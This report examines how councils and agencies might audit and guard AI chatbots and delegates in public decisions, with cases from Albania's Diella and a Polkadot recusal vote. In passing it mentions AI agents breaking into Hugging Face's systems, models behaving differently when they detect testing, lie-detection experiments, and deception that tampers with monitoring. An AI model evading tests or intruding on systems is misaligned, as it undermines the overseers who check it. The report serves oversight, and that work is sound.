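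Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though workers investigated the same share of families overall. This is much better evidence of benefit than agreement with reviewers, because neither the tool nor the workers produced the hospital records. Workers seem to have used the score to focus on other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances, and they didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Measuring success by agreement with the tool would have missed this.

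The results by group are less certain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Child protection is also easier to evaluate than a town vote. It involves thousands of separate decisions, so evaluators can show workers the scores for some families but not others, whereas the town decides about the depot only once.

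### Letting affected people set the criteria

Measuring benefit to the community requires choosing the boundary of the community, the welfare measure and the outcomes to track. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving people affected by AI decisions a say in such choices. The proposal is modelled on a programme at the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, which recruits and trains patients to help decide how companies should test a drug, which results count, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, would try something similar when buying AI systems, as would the National Institute of Standards and Technology when shaping standards.

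The proposal is about decisions on individuals, such as who gets a housing voucher or bail. Part of its reasoning is that different statistical definitions of fairness can't all be met at once, so the people affected should help choose among them. Measures of community benefit, such as the sum, the product and the position of the worst off, can also conflict, so the people affected should help choose among those too. In the depot vote, a panel of residents could require the audit to report effects on tenants separately. The panel should set its criteria before anyone scores the options, because people who have seen the scores can choose whichever measure favours their own street.

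The Federation acknowledges that such schemes can become "participation washing", in which people attend meetings but don't influence the decision. A council could guard against this by letting the panel delay the chatbot's launch, or at least by publishing a reply to each of the panel's recommendations. A panel with no power probably does more harm than no panel, because it makes the council's choices look like the residents'.

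Another objection is cost. Paying 12 residents £15 an hour for four three-hour evenings would cost £2,160, before training and staff time. That is little compared with the cost of 300 homes, but it could be more than a small council pays for the chatbot. Not paying residents would save money but would exclude those who can't afford to give up four evenings.

The panel could also be captured. A vendor that trains its members can influence what they think is worth measuring, and a well-organised residents' group can fill the seats with its own supporters. Choosing members at random makes this harder, but a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the town (0.9¹² = 0.28). Reserving seats for particular groups solves that problem, but someone has to decide which groups get them. The families who would move in from elsewhere aren't on the town's electoral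 roll, though the council could invite some from its housing waiting list.

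## Guardrails on what the system may do

Auditors usually find a failure after it has done harm, whereas guardrails are supposed to prevent failures or limit the damage. An operator could adopt every guardrail below and still run a biased system, so an auditor has to test whether each one works in practice.

### Limits on the role

The simplest guardrail specifies whether a system may inform people, recommend a choice, or cast a vote itself. This addresses the risk that one model's leaning will sway thousands of votes at once. For the depot vote, the council could instruct the chatbot to explain the plan but never to say how anyone should vote.

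An auditor would ask for a recommendation as a resident might ("I rent near the depot and money is tight, so which box do I tick?") and keep pressing after the first refusal. The Dutch election test suggests that a ban on recommendations could stop a chatbot from repeatedly ranking the same two parties first. But the ban does little about slanted information, because a chatbot that always mentions rents and never parking can still push residents towards the homes without recommending anything.

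For delegates, the limit could be a cap on their share of the vote. Suppose the delegates' errors favour the homes by a net ten points. Recorded support then rises by ten points if delegates cast every vote, but by only one point if they cast a tenth of the votes. An auditor can check the cap from the voting records if delegates have to identify themselves.

### Published instructions

The council would publish the full, dated text of the operator's instructions to the chatbot and list the documents that the chatbot searches. Residents could then see slant that is otherwise hidden from them, such as a system prompt that favours the council's own documents.

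This only helps if the live chatbot is using the published prompt and documents. To check, an auditor can give them to the same version of the model, then ask this copy and the live chatbot the same 100 questions several times each. If the live chatbot's answers differ from the copy's by more than the copy's own answers to the same question differ from each other, the council is probably using something it hasn't published.

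Hall's trial showed that small changes to a delegate's instructions can change its votes, which is a reason to publish the instructions. Whether publication protects voters is less clear, because few residents will read a system prompt and a bias can sway even people who know about it. The main benefit is probably that journalists and the losing side will read the instructions, and that officials will avoid writing lines they would have to defend. Publication also lets someone who knows how a delegate weighs proposals write a proposal to suit it.

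*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a plan for governing US agencies' use of AI, would go further by requiring agencies to present credible alternatives, with the strongest arguments for them, when they use AI to explain their proposals to the public. The tool's design choices could also become part of the official record, so that people could challenge those choices in court.

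### Warnings about wording

A model's advice can change when someone rewords the question. One guardrail has the system ask the model each question in several wordings and warn the user if the advice changes. A system acting as a delegate would instead abstain or ask whoever it represents.

The Brazilian study found that even the order of the options can change the advice. How well a warning works depends partly on how many wordings the system tests. If one wording in ten reverses the advice, a set of five has a 41% chance of including one that does, and a set of 20 has an 88% chance. But a set of 20 will also trigger a warning 18% of the time when only one wording in 100 reverses the advice, and residents who see warnings constantly will stop reading them.

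The auditor should write new wordings of the questions, because an operator can tune the system to wordings it wrote itself. A good warning appears on most of the questions where the auditor's wordings change the advice, and on few others. To test whether the warning also changes what people do, the council could show it to a random half of residents and see whether they are more likely than the rest to check the plan for themselves.

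### Several different models

To reduce the risk that one model's quirks decide a vote, an operator can also ask three models from different developers and follow the majority, or send any disagreement to a person. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from a shared cause that leads all three to the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Those shared errors also produce no disagreement, so they are never sent to a person.

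On political questions, the overlap between models may be large. The four chatbots in the Dutch test favoured the same two parties, and in the study of 16 languages, the choice of model made little difference. An auditor can measure the overlap by testing the models on questions with known answers. Two models that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions should share about ten errors by chance. If they share 50, the second model adds much less protection than an independent one would.

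### Cited sources and logged reasons

Besides citations, which let residents check an answer, the council would keep logs that let an auditor reconstruct it. The logs would contain each question and answer, the passages the chatbot retrieved, and the versions of the model and its instructions, stored in a form that reveals later tampering. If an official acted on the answer, the log should record that too.

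Logged reasons are less reliable than logged facts. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo calls these "hallucinated rationales" and suggests comparing each citation with the record, then testing whether the stated factors affect the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if the chatbot attributes its advice to a forecast of lower rents, the auditor can substitute a forecast of higher rents and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the forecast probably wasn't the reason for it.

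As Caputo points out, officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so a fair test would compare the model with officials. Neither of his checks catches omissions, though. An answer can cite the developer's traffic report accurately and leave out the objectors' report.

### Recusal and the Polkadot vote

Judges and councillors normally step aside when they have a personal interest in a decision. A similar conflict arises when an AI delegate votes on its own funding, or when a chatbot advises a council on whether to renew the chatbot's contract, because the system's maker has a financial interest in the outcome.

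In September 2025, a company put a recusal rule to the token holders of Polkadot, a blockchain network that makes decisions by vote. Under Clawbird's *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol* (2025), any delegate that used AI should consider stepping aside from votes that:

- affect the oversight of AI in governance
- change the delegation practices of whoever gave the delegate its votes
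- affect the delegate's own operation or funding
- create or change systems for detecting conflicts of interest

The proposal also had five rules on transparency. Delegates would have to disclose every person, AI system and organisation involved in a decision, announce any delegation before the vote, and quantify each participant's contribution. The original delegate would share responsibility for the vote, and the conflict rules would apply to everyone in the chain. If the proposal passed, it would take effect at once, and delegates would have 30 days to comply.

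Token holders rejected it. One voter, Le Nexus, objected to the bureaucracy and argued that CyberGov, an existing AI voting bot, already had good standards.

That objection has some force, because nobody can say precisely how much of a vote came from the AI and how much from the person who approved it, so the numbers would have been close to guesswork. The recusal rule was mandatory according to the summary, but in the text delegates only "should consider" recusal, and the penalty for ignoring the rule was a review and "potential adjustments". The rejection therefore doesn't show that voters would refuse a short, firm rule.

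Recusal also takes votes away from people. If AI delegates hold 40% of the votes and all abstain, 31% of the total is enough to win. Clawbird acknowledged that recusal could leave gaps and suggested extra human oversight. It would be better to return the votes to the people who delegated them, with enough notice for them to vote.

An auditor can test an AI delegate for a conflict of interest whether or not a rule covers such conflicts. The auditor writes pairs of proposals that differ only in who gains, such as a contract for the delegate's maker and the same contract for a rival. If the delegate supports its maker's version more often across many pairs, it should not vote on its maker's affairs. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it is impartial, because the maker could still change the delegate's instructions before an important vote.

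### The Model and System Dossier

Most of these guardrails depend on records that an operator may not have kept. Caputo wants US agencies to compile a Model and System Dossier for each AI system they rely on when making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would become part of the official record that courts already review. The depot questions below are hypothetical.

| Part of the dossier | What the agency would record | Question for the depot chatbot |
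|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | What the system does, and how often humans overrule it | Does it ever recommend a vote? |
| Data | Where its data comes from, with known gaps | Whose reports does it search? |
| Performance | Error rates, broken down by group and type of case | Is it equally accurate in every language? |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make it fail, and the agency's response | Can a planted document change its answers? |
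| Monitoring | How the agency will notice a decline | Who reads the logs each week? |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about one decision | Can the council find the answer a resident got? |
| Change log | Every change to the model or its data, with reasons | Did the model change during the campaign? |
| Responsibility | The officials who own, change and review it | Who can switch it off? |
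| Vendor terms | Audit rights, data access and trade secrets | May an outsider test it? |

The amount of detail would depend on the stakes. Caputo would also send high-impact systems to a central reviewer, possibly in the White House budget office. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. At ten working days each, one round of central reviews would take about 20 staff-years, which a national government could afford.

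Grading systems by risk could misclassify those that affect collective decisions. Caputo contrasts a low-risk website chatbot that answers common questions with a system that decides welfare claims. The depot chatbot fits the low-risk description, and no single answer does anyone much harm. Its risk comes from giving thousands of voters the same slant. Caputo counts the number of people affected, so a reviewer could still class the chatbot as high-impact, but only if someone thinks to add up the small effects.

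Under the proposal, courts would also presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. The presumption would give agencies a reason to test their systems, but it could also reward them for choosing an easy test or a lenient verifier. The proposal has not yet been tried in practice.

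### Suspension after a failure or an update

A vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and earlier test results then no longer describe the system in use. Caputo proposes that an agency update its dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect whenever a change is "material". A change could be material if it alters the pattern of outcomes, the factors behind them, or the effect on particular groups. Replacing the model's basic design might also count. If a change effectively amends the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule.

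A council needs something faster, because a ballot campaign may last only a few weeks. It could keep 200 test questions and rerun them after each update. Suppose the old model, asked every question twice, changes the substance of its answer to eight of them, and the new model's answers differ in substance from the old model's on 30. The extra 22 changes are probably due to the update, and the council should take the chatbot offline until someone has read the changed answers. It should also suspend the chatbot without waiting for a meeting after certain failures, such as giving a wrong polling date.

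An auditor can test this guardrail with a drill. They swap the model in a private copy of the system, or report a serious error, and time how long the council takes to notice and act. They should also find out what residents would use if the system were switched off, since losing their only source of answers two days before a vote would harm them too. One camp might invent failures to shut down a chatbot whose facts it dislikes, so the council should write down beforehand what counts as a failure and who confirms it.

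### Human sign-off

Operators most often promise that a person will make the final decision. This is meant to keep the machine's errors from taking effect, but it works only if the person notices them. Caputo warns of automation bias, in which people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when their job is to check it.

The evidence from real decisions is mixed. An older study by Imai and Jiang found, in early data from a US court trial, that giving judges a risk score had little overall effect on their decisions, which is closer to ignoring the score than following it. In Grimon and Mills's 2025 trial in child protection, workers looked at the score in most decisions without simply following it, and fewer children ended up in hospital with injuries. The civil servants who checked Consult's themes changed them for 40% of responses, even though the median check took 23 seconds. By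 contrast, only eight of 91 users on Habermolt ever revised an opinion that an agent had written for them.

Paid staff may correct machines more than volunteers do because checking is their job and they have other information to compare with the machine's. But the four tasks differ in so many ways that this is only a guess. The amount of correction also doesn't show whether people corrected the right things.

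Caputo suggests monitoring how often officials override the system and treating it as a warning sign if an official never does. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether an official is catching errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and two officials each have an override rate of 5%. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations. The other overrides 50 at random, which catches two or three of the errors and rejects about 47 good recommendations.

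**Planted errors** can tell the two apart. An auditor slips known mistakes into the ordinary workload, counts how many the official catches, and removes any the official misses before they do harm. Even an official who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run, so the auditor should pool results across a team. The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones. Consult was weak on unusual reasons that didn't fit its list, and an official who spots a plainly wrong theme may still overlook a missing one.

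Reviewers also have limited time. If the members of J.P. Morgan Asset Management's stewardship team spent half an hour on each of the 3,200 or so proposals each of them handles, they would each need 1,600 hours, or nearly a full working year. Even with help from portfolio managers, such a firm has to choose which votes to review closely. A sensible rule would select votes where the stakes are high or the model's confidence is low, plus a random sample of the rest to catch some of the errors made with high confidence.

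For the most serious decisions, Caputo would have officials write their own reasons instead of just clicking "approve". This is meant to take effort, but an official can now ask a chatbot to write the reasons. Asking officials for a provisional decision before showing them the machine's advice may be more effective. The auditor can then see how often the advice changed their minds and whether the changes were for the better.

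Reviewers also need the power to overrule the tool. If overriding it requires a page of explanation and agreeing takes one click, most of them will learn to agree. An auditor should compare the work each choice requires and ask what happened to the last few people who disagreed with the tool.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct errors that an official missed. Caputo argues that explaining a decision to the person it affects helps them find mistakes, and that AI could tell people without lawyers about deadlines and what further evidence would help. This fits decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims. But in a vote nobody receives a personal refusal, and a resident may never learn that a chatbot misled them.

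The council could instead let anyone challenge an answer and promise a reply within two days. If the challenge is valid, the council would correct the chatbot and use its logs to work out how many others got the same answer. An auditor could submit 20 challenges, half of them valid, with equal numbers from each camp, and compare the replies.

Some errors will surface only after the vote. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision made with a flawed system could harm people the flaw didn't affect, so courts may do better to order a repair. A similar rule could work for ballots. If a chatbot gave 200 residents the wrong polling date and the plan passed by 90 votes, the council has a case for rerunning the vote. If the plan passed by 900, correcting the chatbot and publishing the error is probably enough.

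### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it on Microsoft and OpenAI models, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister who would oversee all public procurement contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). GovInsider describes a plan for Diella to eventually handle all procurement decisions.

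The presidential decree that approved the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The change of role also led to a lawsuit. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha licensed her face and voice for the website's chatbot and says nobody told her about the ministerial role. The government rejects her claim.

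So far, Diella's documented work has been helping people get official documents. The Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents by September 2025. In November 2026, a video message in Diella's name gave totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). The latest version, Diella 4.0, takes requests in ordinary language and helps complete the paperwork. It covers 19 services, according to Sheshi's *E-Albania lehtëson aksesin në shërbime* (2026). These figures show that people use the tool, but not whether the documents were correct or whether anyone benefited.

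There is little sign that Diella has decided any tenders. Shehu quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence of autonomous decisions, and Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understood that AKSHI would buy a different system for procurement. Charter97, a news site, cites a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis that credits Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with Rama's statement, when he presented the new procurement model in November 2026, that the government was ready to start building the electronic system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

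The government has published few safeguards. It has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the government has yet to explain fully how Diella will oversee tenders. In October 2025, DW found no published details of the training data, the code or human supervision. AHC and SCIDEV's *AI and Human Rights* (2025) concluded that officials had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive assessment of human rights risks. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages, but Brojka found nothing in the amendments about who would monitor a system or answer for its errors. AKSHI did not reply to her questions.

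The November plan would limit Diella to supervising technical specifications, spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while decisions would "remain human". This is a clear and sensible retreat from the original announcement. But whoever writes a specification can often determine which company wins, and an official who signs at the end may not notice that the requirements fit only one bidder. The 2024 amendments also let AI automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint, which is effectively a decision.

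AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is a problem too. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors also suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An incorruptible algorithm would not have helped him, because it can't assess an appeal that someone withdraws out of fear. A recusal rule would at least keep a system built by AKSHI from handling AKSHI's own tenders.

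It is unclear when AI will start work on procurement. An October 2026 Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, reports the economy minister's promise of a start "within autumn". The government's undated account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of the following year, which seems more likely because nobody had begun to build the system in November. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Before the procurement work starts, the government still has time to publish Diella's instructions, plan a test of human sign-off and name someone other than the prime minister who can switch the system off.

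## Who audits, with what independence, access and evidence

If a council evaluates its own chatbot, residents who lost the vote are unlikely to trust the findings. They may not trust an outside auditor either if the chatbot's vendor chose the auditor, decided what the auditor could see and supplied the logs.

### The steps of an audit

An outside audit of the depot chatbot could have eight steps:

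1. The auditor sets the scope, meaning which systems, dates and languages the audit covers.
2. The auditor writes down the criteria, including which meaning of impartiality applies and what score passes.
3. The council and the vendor give the auditor access to the chatbot, its instructions, its documents and its logs.
4. The auditor runs the tests.
5. The auditor gathers evidence that tests can't supply, such as staff interviews and records of what residents saw, and checks whether anyone could have altered it.
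6. The auditor writes a report with a verdict, the reasons for it and a list of what the audit left out.
7. The council and the vendor point out factual errors, the auditor corrects them, and the council fixes the faults.
8. The auditor repeats the relevant tests whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change.

A mistake in an audit's scope can undermine the rest of the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of an organisation as if it were the whole. An audit might correctly find that a company's main product works well but miss a riskier version the company built for one customer. In the depot campaign, an auditor could clear the website chatbot while a clerk uses another of the vendor's tools to write a leaflet for every household.

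The criteria must be set before the results are known, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark to fit the scores. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. This matters for political bias because most published scores come from developers' own tests.

An audited company can probably soften a verdict most easily at the correction step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It published its original review, a second version that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix on the differences between the two, so readers can see what the company's response changed. A council's auditor could do the same at almost no cost.

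How often to repeat the tests depends on how fast each part of the system changes. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor might review a council's staff rules once a year, test the chatbot after each new model, and use software to monitor the system prompt continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse when one of them changed. That is hard to manage in a short campaign. If the vendor updates the model every week, the finding will lapse with each update, so the council might do better to have the vendor freeze the model until after the vote.

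### What two auditors would have to share

Two competent auditors could test the same chatbot and reach opposite verdicts. One might compare matched letters for and against the homes, while the other asks supporters and opponents whether they approve of the answers. They might also use different graders, or disagree about whether a refusal counts as a failure.

Two auditors who follow identical rules can still reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose a chatbot treats both sides evenly in 97% of all possible pairs of requests, the pass mark is 95%, and each auditor writes 100 pairs. Each auditor would fail the chatbot about 8% of the time, and the two would disagree about 15% of the time. Giving them the same requests would remove this source of disagreement, but a vendor that sees the requests in advance can tune the chatbot to them. A standard could instead treat scores within a set range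 of the pass mark as inconclusive and require a second round with new requests.

For two auditors to agree, a standard has to settle the method, and the town has to settle some matters that no national body can decide for it. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Part of the audit | What a standard should fix | What should stay local |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of impartiality | A short list of definitions, with a way to measure each | Which definition suits this decision |
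| Sides | How to identify groups, and how small a group can be | Who the groups are |
| Questions | How many, in how many wordings, and who may see them early | Their content and languages |
| Grader | The model, its version, its prompt and a check against people's grades | Which residents supply those grades |
| Verdict | The margin of error and the treatment of refusals | The pass mark |

The council would have to record its local choices before either auditor starts. Otherwise each auditor would make those choices separately, and their verdicts could differ again.

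### Who should write the standard

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) asked people who build, use or audit AI systems how their organisations check these systems. Most described internal rules, often improvised for each project, and the researchers concluded that no consistent standard applies across organisations.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a nonprofit that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The main argument for such a board is that companies that pay for their own audits would have much less to gain from shopping around for a lenient auditor, because every auditor would have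 to follow the same rules and would risk losing accreditation for bending them. A board could also revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The usual objection is that industry would end up writing the rules. Developers know their systems best, so any board will need their help, but they have an interest in tests that their systems already pass. The problem can arise even without bad intentions. Kim and colleagues' grading scheme compares a system with "baseline industry expectations", which they drew from existing tools and their own experience, so a fault shared across the industry could pass as normal. In the Dutch election, four chatbots favoured the same two parties, and all four would have met a baseline drawn from their own results.

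Auditors have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Kim and colleagues received funding from a university centre sponsored by PwC, one of the largest accounting firms. Neither fact makes the proposals wrong, but a board of developers and auditors would include nobody who represents the voters.

A government with the final say over the standard could also decide what counts as political neutrality towards itself. That is a good reason to limit a board to matters of method, such as sample sizes and checks on graders. The opposing camps in each vote could then approve the test questions.

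### Control, shared components and altered records

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor (P, for principal), which components the auditor's tools share with the audited system (S, for substrate), and who could have altered the evidence (E). They argue that classifying an auditor as either independent or not, as professional codes generally do, is too crude for AI systems, especially when the auditor also uses AI.

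| Grade | P: control | S: shared components | E: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator reviews its own system | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the operator pays | A different developer's model and tools | Signed logs, with a fingerprint that an outsider holds |
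| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which program made them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor (P = 3), but the auditor runs the same model as the system under audit (S = 0) and relies on that system's own account (E = 0), the audit gets a 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved pass. An auditor under the operator's control can approve anything, one that shares the system's model can miss the same faults, and altered records can be used to support any conclusion. A vendor that won't disclose which components it uses can score at most 1 on S.

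The S scale rests on some simple mathematics. Let p be the chance that the system's own checks miss a fault, and suppose the auditor's model misses faults at the same rate. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the system's own checks and an auditor each miss 20% of faults (p = 0.2) and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4% of faults. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.9, both miss 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 18.4%. Of the 20 faults in 100 that the system's own checks miss, an independent auditor would catch 16 and the correlated auditor fewer than two.

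Hiring more graders of the same kind doesn't help much. By a formula from survey statistics, n graders with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine graders at ρ = 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8, and even a thousand would count as less than two. Using several developers' models reduces the problem without removing it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text and not auditing anything, so the figure is only a rough guide.

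To see how the scales interact, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would catch faults in an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. They considered four types of fault, including a duplicate invoice with altered payment details and an operator who rewrites the log afterwards. The last column gives the chance that each audit would catch and report the type of fault it handles worst, if the agent had missed it.

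| Audit | P, S, E | Grade | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate tools, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate tools, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, separate tools, hardware-backed records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

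Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from parameters they assumed rather than measured, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault its tools have caught. They warn against using the results as expected detection rates. Under a less generous assumption about the best grade of S, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The zeros are more reliable because they depend on a simpler assumption, that an auditor can't detect that a log was rewritten if the change left no trace in it.

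The lowest-of-three rule also has flaws. In the table, the internal team with separate tools gets a grade of 1 but outperforms an audit that scores 2 on all three scales and catches 45.8% in the worst case. The two audits with a grade of 1 differ by more than 50 points. Averaging the three grades would be worse. In the calculations, the average made an audit look better than it was in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the minimum. Readers of an audit report should get all three grades, and Ghanem and Al-Bander require their publication.

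The most useful lesson for a council is that an outside firm can be less independent than it looks. If the firm grades the depot chatbot's answers with the same model that runs the chatbot, the grading may apply the same standard of neutrality that shaped the answers. Residents who read the answers share no software with the chatbot, so their reading would score 3 on S for that check. They can still miss the same subtle slant that a model misses, because some faults are hard for both people and models to detect.

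None of the three scales covers the auditor's own opinions. An auditor could have no ties to the council or vendor, use separate tools and still feel strongly about the depot. Such feelings hardly matter in an invoice audit, but in an audit of political impartiality they could affect which questions auditors ask and which answers they judge slanted. As a simple safeguard, auditors could declare any stake in the vote, and one reader from each camp could check their judgements.

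Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. One company applied the E scale to its own records of 3,413 web addresses. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped collecting at exactly its size limit, so the record may have covered only the start of the page. Nobody had tampered with those records, and a signature on them would have been valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether collection finished, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out. A tamper-proof log of the depot chatbot's English conversations, for example, is no evidence about its Polish ones.

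### More access or more questions?

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model's inner workings, and companies usually refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this access is worth insisting on. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying each network's size, its access to the target model and the number of queries it could make.

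In the first task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The targets were 1,650 small models trained on artificial data. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

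The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different query. Auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the model's inner layers raised the average score to about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the third task, the auditor had to spot lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the inner layers, it scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one inner layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But on kinds of lies it had not seen in training, the auditor averaged only 0.67, even with full access.

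An even-handedness test resembles the first task because it compares how a chatbot treats two groups of requests. A council's auditor should therefore probably spend its money on more questions before bargaining for access to the vendor's model. This inference comes from small models with five inputs each, so it needs testing on real chatbots. Unlike any real auditor, the auditors in the experiment had also learned from more than a thousand models whose true fairness gaps the researchers knew.

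Questions alone are not enough for the second task, because a vendor could recognise the auditor's account and send it better answers than residents get. Inner layers would help expose this, but an easier check is to ask some of the questions through the public website from ordinary home connections and compare the answers. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason to go beyond tests of the finished model.

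A council chatbot's auditor also needs material such as the system prompt, the document store and the logs. Goyal and colleagues did not vary these, but they suggest adding internal documents and deployment logs to later experiments. For most political questions, an auditor would learn more from the system prompt than from the model's inner layers, and the council can hand over the prompt without asking the model's developer.

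Companies can also limit what outside investigators examine and publish. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

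If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Kim and colleagues would record "inadequate access" as a separate verdict. The separate verdict is more accurate, because an auditor who saw nothing has not found a fault. But a vendor with something to hide would prefer "inadequate access" to a fail, so a council should treat the two verdicts alike when deciding whether to use the chatbot.

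### Levels of assurance

A three-week test and a two-year investigation can both end with "we found no serious problems", but the investigation is much stronger evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, and their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
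|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying the system from outside | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
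| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet achievable, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 with enough investment.

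At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one the public uses. In an audit of political impartiality, this would show whether a developer's even-handedness score holds up and whether the developer had published only its best results. Stating the audit's level would also help, because a voter who reads that a chatbot "passed an audit" might otherwise assume that the auditor looked for deception.

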